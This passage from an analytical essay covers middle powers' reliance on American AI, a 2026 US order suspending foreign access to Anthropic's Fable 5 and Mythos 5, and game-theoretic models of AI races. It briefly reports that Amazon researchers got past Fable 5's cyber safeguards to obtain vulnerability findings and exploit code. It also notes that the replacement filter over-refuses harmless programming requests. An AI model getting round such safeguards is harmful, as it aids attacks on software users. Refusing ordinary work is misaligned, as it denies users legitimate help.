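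One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace who was paying whom. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. It suspended Iranian banks again in 2018, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran. This time the European Union wanted trade to continue, but it could not prevent the suspension even though SWIFT is based in Europe, because SWIFT could not risk American penalties.

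The chokepoint effect is strongest in chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has used the same power to influence friendly countries. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised in 2023 to phase out Chinese hardware so it could keep working with American suppliers, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

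China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths. It announced broad new licensing rules for them in October 2025, and within weeks Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. China suspended the rules for a year, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its export blacklist. The United States was therefore still open to Chinese pressure over minerals, even though it had the best AI models in the world.

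Monitoring is harder with chips, because a chip does not normally send its maker data about what it is computing. American legislators have proposed chips that can verify their location. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features, and the company denied that its chips had them.

Cloud services can be used both to cut off foreign users and to watch them. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off the Indian refiner Nayara Energy's email and other services because the EU had imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American providers wherever they store it. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the American government without French consent.

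Armed forces face a more dangerous version of the same problem. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, in the area. In 2026 the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

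### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, the United States had applied export controls to AI hardware but not to a particular commercial model. Allies' access seemed to be growing. Less than two weeks before the suspension, Anthropic had said it would extend Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.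 The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic complained that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The letter did say that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

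A report from Amazon, whose role CNN uncovered, prompted the letter. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when the company tested them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But if it is right about Kimi, the order denied Europeans an ability that they and Chinese military intelligence could already get from a Chinese company.

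The legal instrument was quick and needed little consultation. It was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something, according to Harvard Law Review. The department relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says that using this rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, and reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

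G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that measures against dangerous AI should not discriminate against trusted partners and challenged anyone to find a more trusted one than Europe. The timing was especially awkward for the Commission because, as Bertuzzi (2026) notes in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, it was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals.

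Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down (Newsday, 2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more conciliatory, saying that European use of the best models served both sides. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access.

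On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed approved organisations, all American according to Anthropic, to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nineteen days. Under the conditions in Lutnick's letter, reported in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to inform it of any malicious activity.

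The company also trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. OpenAI came under similar pressure. It initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request. Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

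The conditions also strengthen the panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days and says it needs the data to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It must now also report malicious activity to the American government. Nothing suggests that American officials read foreign governments' prompts, but a ministry in Paris or Delhi that uses Fable has to trust an American company, and ultimately the American government, to decide what counts as malicious.

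### What nineteen days prove

The suspension shows that the US government can withhold the best AI. It acted within hours, held no vote in Congress, and treated allies the same as rivals. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped a foreign customer, because the company had to obey the order.

It is much weaker evidence that Washington would use this power to extract concessions. The order contained no demands on foreign governments, and Americans lost access to the models too. Leicht thinks the administration wanted to shut Fable down for domestic reasons and used export controls because they were the fastest tool available, without seriously considering the effect on allies. If so, allies would find it hard to protect themselves by bargaining, because they have little to offer a government that isn't thinking about them.

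The race makes leading states more likely to withhold AI from other countries. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes one view of the race, that advanced AI brings military victory. A government that holds this view will want to keep its best systems from third countries as well, in case they leak to its rival. Middle powers therefore become less secure when Washington and Beijing race harder, even if their relations with both stay the same.

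The harm a long cut-off would do is still largely guesswork. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) describes severe disruption in European laboratories that had built the models into their research, which is hard to believe because the models had been out for only three days. Most users could go back to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, or switch to GPT-5.5 or a Chinese open-weight model at modest cost. A similar order against every closed American model would be far more serious, because it would leave only Mistral and the open-weight models, and only users with servers outside American control could rely on them.

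The US government restored access within weeks, so it had reasons to do so, probably including commercial ones. It is unclear whether the complaints at Evian made any difference, because Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department the whole time. The published conditions contain promises from the company to the government, but no promise to foreign users that they won't lose access again.

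### When second-best AI is good enough

Losing access to the best AI model matters little if the next best is good enough. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) therefore makes a state's strategy depend on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

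The Carnegie paper acknowledges that the two are linked, because enormous computing power may both speed up progress and favour whoever has the most of it. Faster progress also widens the gap if the alternatives stay a fixed number of months behind. The table shows that gap in months of progress at today's pace.

| | Progress at today's pace | Progress five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Alternatives trail by 4 months** | 4 | 20 |
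| **Alternatives trail by 12 months** | 12 | 60 |

When AI progress is fast, a state using models four months behind the frontier faces a larger capability gap than a state using models a year behind when progress is slow. The open-weight lag of about four months in 2026 is therefore reassuring only as long as progress does not speed up much.

Fast progress with a wide gap is the worst combination for states outside the frontier. The Carnegie paper calls this Chokepoint World. In this scenario, a few companies have learned to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, so others can't copy their models, while export controls keep China short of chips. The US government then has both the means and a strong reason to restrict access to the models. The best option for some middle powers may be a position in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that makes Washington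 reluctant to cut them off.

The paper's other three worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Tiered Access, the gap between the leader and other states is wide and progress is slow. The leader can still ration its best models, but other states have time to negotiate, and being in a lower tier harms them less when models improve slowly. Contracts for access would be most valuable in this world.

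If progress is fast but the gap between frontier and downloadable models is narrow, nobody can cut a country off from advanced AI. The danger is that other countries will reorganise their industries and public services around it sooner, so a country would presumably have to do the same or fall behind. Its government would do best to spend on adoption and on helping workers change jobs. If progress is slow and the gap is narrow, AI would be more like electricity, and countries would gain an advantage by using it well. In either case, a national frontier model would add little to what a downloaded one could provide.

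The best AI thus gives a decisive advantage in some futures but not in others. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* treats one future as nearly certain, in which the leader's advantage can only grow once AI has automated most AI research. That would follow only if neither leaks nor shortages of chips and power let followers catch up. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* claims more cautiously that rapid progress may widen the gap between middle and great powers and frustrate hopes of autonomy. Even if this is right, it would not show that middle powers should race, because the same rapid progress makes it harder for them to catch up.

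### Building or buying

The suspension divided European researchers over what to do next, The Decoder reports in *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Matthias Hein of Tübingen wants several European providers, because nobody can count on companies to keep publishing open-weight models.

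Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't develop models like Mythos in competition with the United States. He would have Europe secure access to them through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping, who is based in Tübingen, said that Mistral had fallen far behind, that Europe lacks large data centres, and that German power generation is back at its 1985 level.

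These researchers disagree less than they seem to once the purpose of a European model is clear. Röttger is probably right that Europe won't match Mythos soon, but Europe could build or adapt a model good enough to keep tax offices and hospitals running through a cut-off. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy said that sovereignty means being able to use critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, not self-sufficiency. By that standard, a reliable model a year behind the frontier may be worth more to Europe than a more capable one that another government can switch off.

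At the start of June, before the suspension, the European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package, with proposed laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and chip industries. It also plans "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them. They would probably still run on American-designed chips, as Europe's existing public supercomputers do.

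The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would define four assurance levels for cloud services, so that a government could demand more protection from foreign control for a police database than for a museum website. This would be cheaper than insisting on European suppliers for everything, but a ministry asking for the strictest level would have fewer suppliers and would probably pay more. Assurance about who runs a data centre also does not secure its supply of chips.

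Critics of the package say Europe remains years behind its American rivals. European governments are far from agreeing on how much they would spend to undo their dependence, according to Bertuzzi. The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree on it.

### Pooling, contracts, chokepoints and adoption

Middle powers could share the cost of building AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU form a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. In 2024 the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models, and the rest of the world released 13. The think tank believes no member of the club could afford to catch up alone, and it wants the club to invest partly in new approaches to AI in case the present one reaches its limits. Brookings' *Middle power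 AI agency* (2026) also concludes that no middle power can match the two leaders alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful choice.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a smaller group of India, France and Japan, with Airbus as the model. Airbus broke an American near-monopoly, but it started in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003. It had that long because airliners stay on sale for decades. A frontier AI model is out of date within months, so if a consortium of governments took three years to agree on a site and a budget, the model it had planned would be out of date before work began.

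The same article argues that such a bloc could threaten to switch to open-weight models or European chip designs if Washington restricted its supplies. The threat to switch models is believable, although the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The threat to switch chips is much less believable, because European designs would still need a factory to make them, and TSMC owns nearly all the advanced ones.

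Contracts for access are faster and cheaper. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, and buy shares in the companies when they go public. The June order shows that Anthropic can honour such a guarantee only if Washington permits it. Hosting a data centre might make that permission more likely, because the US government would have to consider that the company would lose computing power if relations broke down. But it could also make the host a target. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, according to Gupta.

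Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that betting European industry on integration with American AI companies would lead to further capture. She is responding to proposals that Europe offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to get large data centres built. Her warning is fair about one-sided deals, since a state that pays for a data centre it can't use without the company's model takes on another dependence. It would do better to insist on being able to run other models on the same machines.

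A closer alliance with one of the two leaders gives a state more reliable access to models, but on the leader's terms. Chatham House warns that a junior partner has few options if the leader's priorities change, and may have to accept standards and regulations that its own public doesn't want. Such a state would give up choice over its own rules in return for access, which defeats much of the purpose of seeking access.

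Controlling a supply chokepoint seems better in principle, and the Carnegie paper describes it as valuable in almost every future. But very few countries control one, and using it is risky. The Dutch government could in theory threaten to stop ASML's exports, but the US could retaliate by withholding American parts. China's threat over rare earths worked in 2025 partly because China could withstand the retaliation. A chokepoint is most useful to a smaller state when other countries know about it and the state doesn't have to use it.

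A country can adopt AI quickly without building a frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks middle powers benefit from being free of a race they were never going to win. A government that doesn't have to fund a frontier laboratory can put the money into hospitals, schools and small businesses that use AI.

Yet adoption also deepens dependence. Forethought argues that heavy use protects a country, because cutting it off would cost AI companies more, but Geiping argues that a shutdown could seriously damage an economy that no longer functions without strong AI. Both effects are real, but the country's loss would be larger, because the company would lose one market among many, while the country might lose a tool that all its industries use. Adoption increases a state's autonomy only if the state can switch to another model quickly.

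### The United States, China and middle powers

The United States has the least to fear from dependence on other countries' models. It has the best ones, and it would have to lose its lead and then fall well behind before it needed China's. American companies can also fund most of the race from sales and investment. The country depends on others mainly for TSMC's factories and China's rare earths, and racing deepens this dependence by increasing demand for both. To protect its autonomy, the United States therefore has good reason to stay near the frontier, but it doesn't need to go as fast as it can.

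The argument is stronger for China. The United States already withholds its best chips and, at least in principle, its best models, so China can't secure either by contract. If it stopped developing AI, it would depend on a rival that has shown it will cut off supply. Developing its own chips and models protects China from this, at great expense, but most of the protection comes from having them at all rather than from being first.

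Middle powers have the most to lose from dependence, but they are also the least likely to escape it by racing. A national programme is worthwhile if its chance of reaching the frontier and staying there, multiplied by the yearly loss from dependence that success would prevent, exceeds its yearly cost. Suppose that staying at the frontier costs $50 billion a year. That is less than 0.2% of the American economy but about 2% of Canada's, or roughly what Canada spends on defence. If Canada had a one-in-ten chance of success, the programme would be worthwhile only if success would prevent yearly losses of more than a fifth of national income.

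A failed programme would still leave trained engineers and a usable second-best model, so the threshold is somewhat lower. But success would not end Canada's dependence on foreign chips. In a Chokepoint World the losses might conceivably be that large, but Canada would also be less likely to reach the frontier.

For the EU as a whole, $50 billion is about a quarter of one per cent of yearly output, so it could afford a frontier programme if its governments agreed on one and found the chips and electricity. A middle power that tried this alone would have to take the money from defence, health or wider use of AI, and would lose much of its freedom to decide how to spend public money. It would be more independent with a good second-best model, computing power that no foreign government can switch off, and a well-rehearsed plan for changing suppliers.

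## What models and an experiment show about speed and safety

A government decides how careful developers must be before they release an AI system when it sets safety requirements, and leaves that decision to companies when it sets none. Officials and executives who choose less safety often blame a rival, but they usually have other reasons too, so observers can't tell from their decisions how much the rival limited their choice. Researchers can exclude those other reasons from a formal model. They specify what each competitor wants and what it gives up by being careful, then calculate how careful it will be.

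### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and several later papers extend the model. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

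A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Skimping on safety can easily decide the race when μ is small, but it gains teams little when μ is large, because their capabilities then tend to be far apart. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

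Each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point, so a capability gap is also the amount of extra safety the leading team can add without falling behind. If complete safety would delay a release by a year, a team six months ahead of its rival would have a capability gap of 0.5.

### What the leader can afford

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety level *a*. The follower can accept defeat, which gives it (1 − *e*)*a*. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *a* − *D* and win, which gives it almost *a* − *D*. It accepts defeat as long as

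(1 − *e*)*a* ≥ *a* − *D*, which simplifies to *a* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader's payoff from winning is *a*, so it wants to be as safe as it can without losing. It therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula. The table shows the results for a capability gap of 0.3.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it accepts defeat | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
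|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are equal because the leader goes exactly as far as it can before the follower would rather overtake it.

The leader's safety depends only on the ratio of the gap to the enmity, so doubling the gap helps as much as halving the enmity. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe, and a bigger gap adds nothing. A policy that widens the gap can make the leader less safe if it also makes the rival more hostile. If export controls raised the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.44.

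Two equally capable teams take no precautions, and neither gains anything from the race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe a similar extreme in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), where companies cut safety until winning is barely worthwhile.

The leader could still choose complete safety whatever the follower does, but its payoff would be lower. If enmity is 0.6, the gap is 0.3, and the leader publicly commits to a safety level of 1, the follower wins with a safety level of almost 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 30%, but the leader's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.28. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, though it follows from their payoffs. In the model, the leader keeps all its options under rivalry, but the safest one leaves it worse off, so its autonomy depends on whether it can bear that loss.

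AI developers lose less by being cautious when they are less hostile to the rival who might win. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests reducing hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise by AI companies to give away much of any enormous profits, which would narrow the difference between winning and losing. Governments would find it harder to make a similar promise if they fear a rival's military power.

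### How information can raise the risk

The leader's formula applies when every team's capability is public. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. In the table, *n* is the number of teams, and no team chooses a safety level above 1.

| What the teams know | Safety level |
|---|---|
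| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) for every team |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | *D*/*e* for the leader |

The formula for complete ignorance is the easiest to derive. All teams choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *t*, its chance of winning rises by *t*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The cut also adds *t* to the chance of disaster if the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

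Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team then can't tell whether cutting corners would make it the winner or only make a victory it would have had anyway more dangerous.

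When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take large risks, so a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the danger arises whenever the top two teams are close, even if both are strong. Public information is therefore usually worse than private information at high enmity or high μ. The third row shows the exception noted in the paper, where enmity and μ are both low.

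Extra teams make the race more dangerous if capabilities are public or unknown. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and public information, the chance of disaster is 80% for four teams and 67% for two. If three American companies raced against one Chinese company, merging the American projects would reduce the risk, although the model assumes that the American companies dislike each other's success as much as the Chinese company's. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed.

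### When luck can decide the race

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

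More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. Decisiveness also determines whether openness improves safety. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, the level at which a state 0.3 ahead would win 86% of the time.

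They illustrate this with the Cold War. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up over the supposed missile gap by credibly disclosing how few missiles it had. When the Soviet Union did show its capability by launching Sputnik in October 1957, the United States was close behind and hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. These cases make the mechanism easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

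AI capabilities are partly public, since evaluators regularly publish comparisons of American and Chinese models. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Followers have matched leading models within months, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. If that continues, publishing capabilities should lower the risk. Even then, a government that wrongly believes the race is about to be decided would cut safety.

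Two of the model's extensions fit AI fairly well. In the first, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, as they would if both sides released dangerous systems during the race. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and takes less care. In the second, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that would choose a high safety level against a careful rival chooses a lower one against a less concerned rival, so its safety policy depends partly on another country's politics.

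Secrecy can also be harmful when rivals are trying to restrain each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose only once and can't reward a rival's restraint, so information can't help sustain a slower pace in this way.

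### Safer technology and frustrated followers

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and keep learning. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Until then, every deployment might win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both states.

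One result is that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The table shows how the states' actions depend on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state deploys it.

| Risk per deployment | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both always deploy the most powerful version |
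| About 17% to 20% | The follower waits until it has caught up |
| Above about 20% | The leader waits too, and both deploy a weaker version if the follower catches up |

If engineers reduced this risk from 21% to 16%, both states would start to deploy a version they had avoided, and the overall risk would rise. Only a much larger improvement would bring the overall risk back down. The comparison uses the safest equilibrium in each case, so states that distrust each other may do worse.

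Safety research still helps when enmity is high, because states are then more likely to deploy the most powerful version anyway. The result does mean that a government judging a safety improvement has to consider both the technology and what the improvement might lead its rival to deploy.

The other result is that a wide gap is not always safe. A follower waits if it has little hope of winning or can tolerate defeat. But a hostile follower with a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands, though it would be more careful if it caught up. A more hostile follower will gamble on a smaller chance of success. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a leader that knows its rival's capability always wins, so a desperate follower never gets the chance to cause a disaster.

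A government that wants to keep China behind for safety should therefore want the gap to be either small or very large. The four-to-eight-month gap that most evaluators found in 2026 might be just wide enough to frustrate a capable follower. Nobody has measured the model's parameters for AI, so this is a worrying possibility rather than a forecast.

Speed can reduce safety even if nobody cuts a safety budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before the next level arrives. If a new level arrives every six months instead of every twelve, the same team has half as long to study each one. Better AI tools could make up for some of the lost time, but they would have to speed up safety research as much as everything else.

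### When a safety rule helps the competitors

If rivalry makes everyone less careful than they would like to be, a rule that binds them all could leave them better off. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies when this is true, using a model in which acting safely reduces a developer's payoff, while acting unsafely is faster but risks a setback. The paper concludes that the answer depends on how large the risk is and how soon somebody can win. A rule is useful when unsafe development is attractive to each developer but bad for the group, and can do harm when the risk is small enough to be worth taking.

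*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a version of this model with payoffs simple enough to show where the boundaries are. Two players race for nine rounds on average. A safe move takes a player one step forward, and an unsafe move takes it one and a half steps and earns more in that round. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, which is more likely the larger its share of unsafe moves. The table gives expected payoffs for players who always make the same kind of move.

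| Risk for a winner who was always unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 30% | 59 | 48 | 85 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a risk of 10%, a rule requiring safety would make both players slightly worse off. At 30%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the rule would raise each player's payoff from 48 to 59. At 60% and 90%, they are in a stag hunt. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 13% and a stag hunt at about 51%.

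The harm in these figures falls only on the player who caused it. If a setback also hurt the public, a rule could be worthwhile even when the risk is much lower.

Unconditional restraint is never stable in this game, even in the stag hunt, because a player can gain by making one unsafe move against a rival that is always safe. That player finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with the 90% risk, it faces only a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 units instead of 59.

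Oversight can change a developer's best choice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that others discover a developer's unsafe conduct and refuse to use its products. If a player in the 30% row lost everything when its unsafe conduct was discovered, a 31% chance of discovery would be enough to make safety the better choice against a safe rival.

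### The 2026 experiment

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people play this game. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the study. The researchers paired participants and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's move, progress and accumulated risk.

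The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The highest possible risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% chance of losing everything. The prize of 100 units was worth £2.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypotheses that players would be safer with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. The two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, and players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how they played.

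The researchers added the 10% group later. The table covers the choices that the 338 people in their main analysis made from the second round on.

| Highest possible risk | Participants | Share from South Africa | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 69% | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 23% | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 43% | 56% |

Players in the 10% group were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe. (One caption in the paper has this reversed, but the averages are clear.) The groups played at different times and came from different mixes of countries, which makes the comparison less reliable. The differences were no longer significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

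The findings about rivals' moves and falling behind are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. They come from a logistic regression on 2,888 choices by 172 pairs. A positive coefficient means that an Unsafe choice was more likely. These are the main results from the fullest version:

| Predictor | Coefficient | *p*-value | Odds of choosing Unsafe multiplied by |
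|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 | 1.8 |
| Player was one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 | 0.74 |
| Extra effect of being one step further ahead if the player's own last choice was Unsafe | 0.466 | 0.011 | 1.6 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 | 1.2 |

The rival's previous move is the strongest predictor, and its effect is significant in every version of this regression that includes it. But in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being generally less careful than others, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is just short of significance at the 5% level. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

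The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the two coefficients on race position add up to 0.170, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The pattern may be real, but another experiment would have to test it as a hypothesis stated in advance.

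The researchers conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. Their design can't establish this, because every participant faced a rival and the same prize. A comparison group of people playing alone would have shown how often people choose Unsafe without a race. They might choose it fairly often, because each player earns 2 units per round when both choose Unsafe and 1 when both choose Safe. The researchers also warn that the regressions don't show that one player's move caused the other's. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

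### From players to states

The models treat each team or state as a single actor with stable aims, but real governments contain ministries, legislatures and companies that want different things. In the models, a team becomes more cautious once its rival drops out. An organisation with a deadline, a budget and a nearly finished weapon may not slow down so easily. Fear of a German bomb helped persuade the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, to accept risks. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

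Unlike the players, a government can also change the rules for several competitors at once, as Congress could for American developers.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues also fixes the value of winning safely at 1, however the race unfolds. In real competition, the prize shrinks if followers can copy the winner within months, and may grow if AI begins to speed up its own development. The participants in the experiment were members of the public playing for a few pounds. They had no voters, generals or intelligence reports to consider, and their mistakes couldn't hurt anyone else. Their behaviour makes it plausible that people respond to a rival's recklessness, but we can't infer from it how strongly a government would.

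None of these models includes a state's choice of architecture, such as open-weight AI models over closed ones or a second chip supplier over a cheaper single one, so they don't support the claim that racing narrows technical choice. The closest they come is μ, which determines how much a team gains by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. If a state could do that, its technical choice would give it more freedom in how carefully it governs AI, but μ is an input to the model, which doesn't explain how a state might change it.

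## Whether one party can slow down alone

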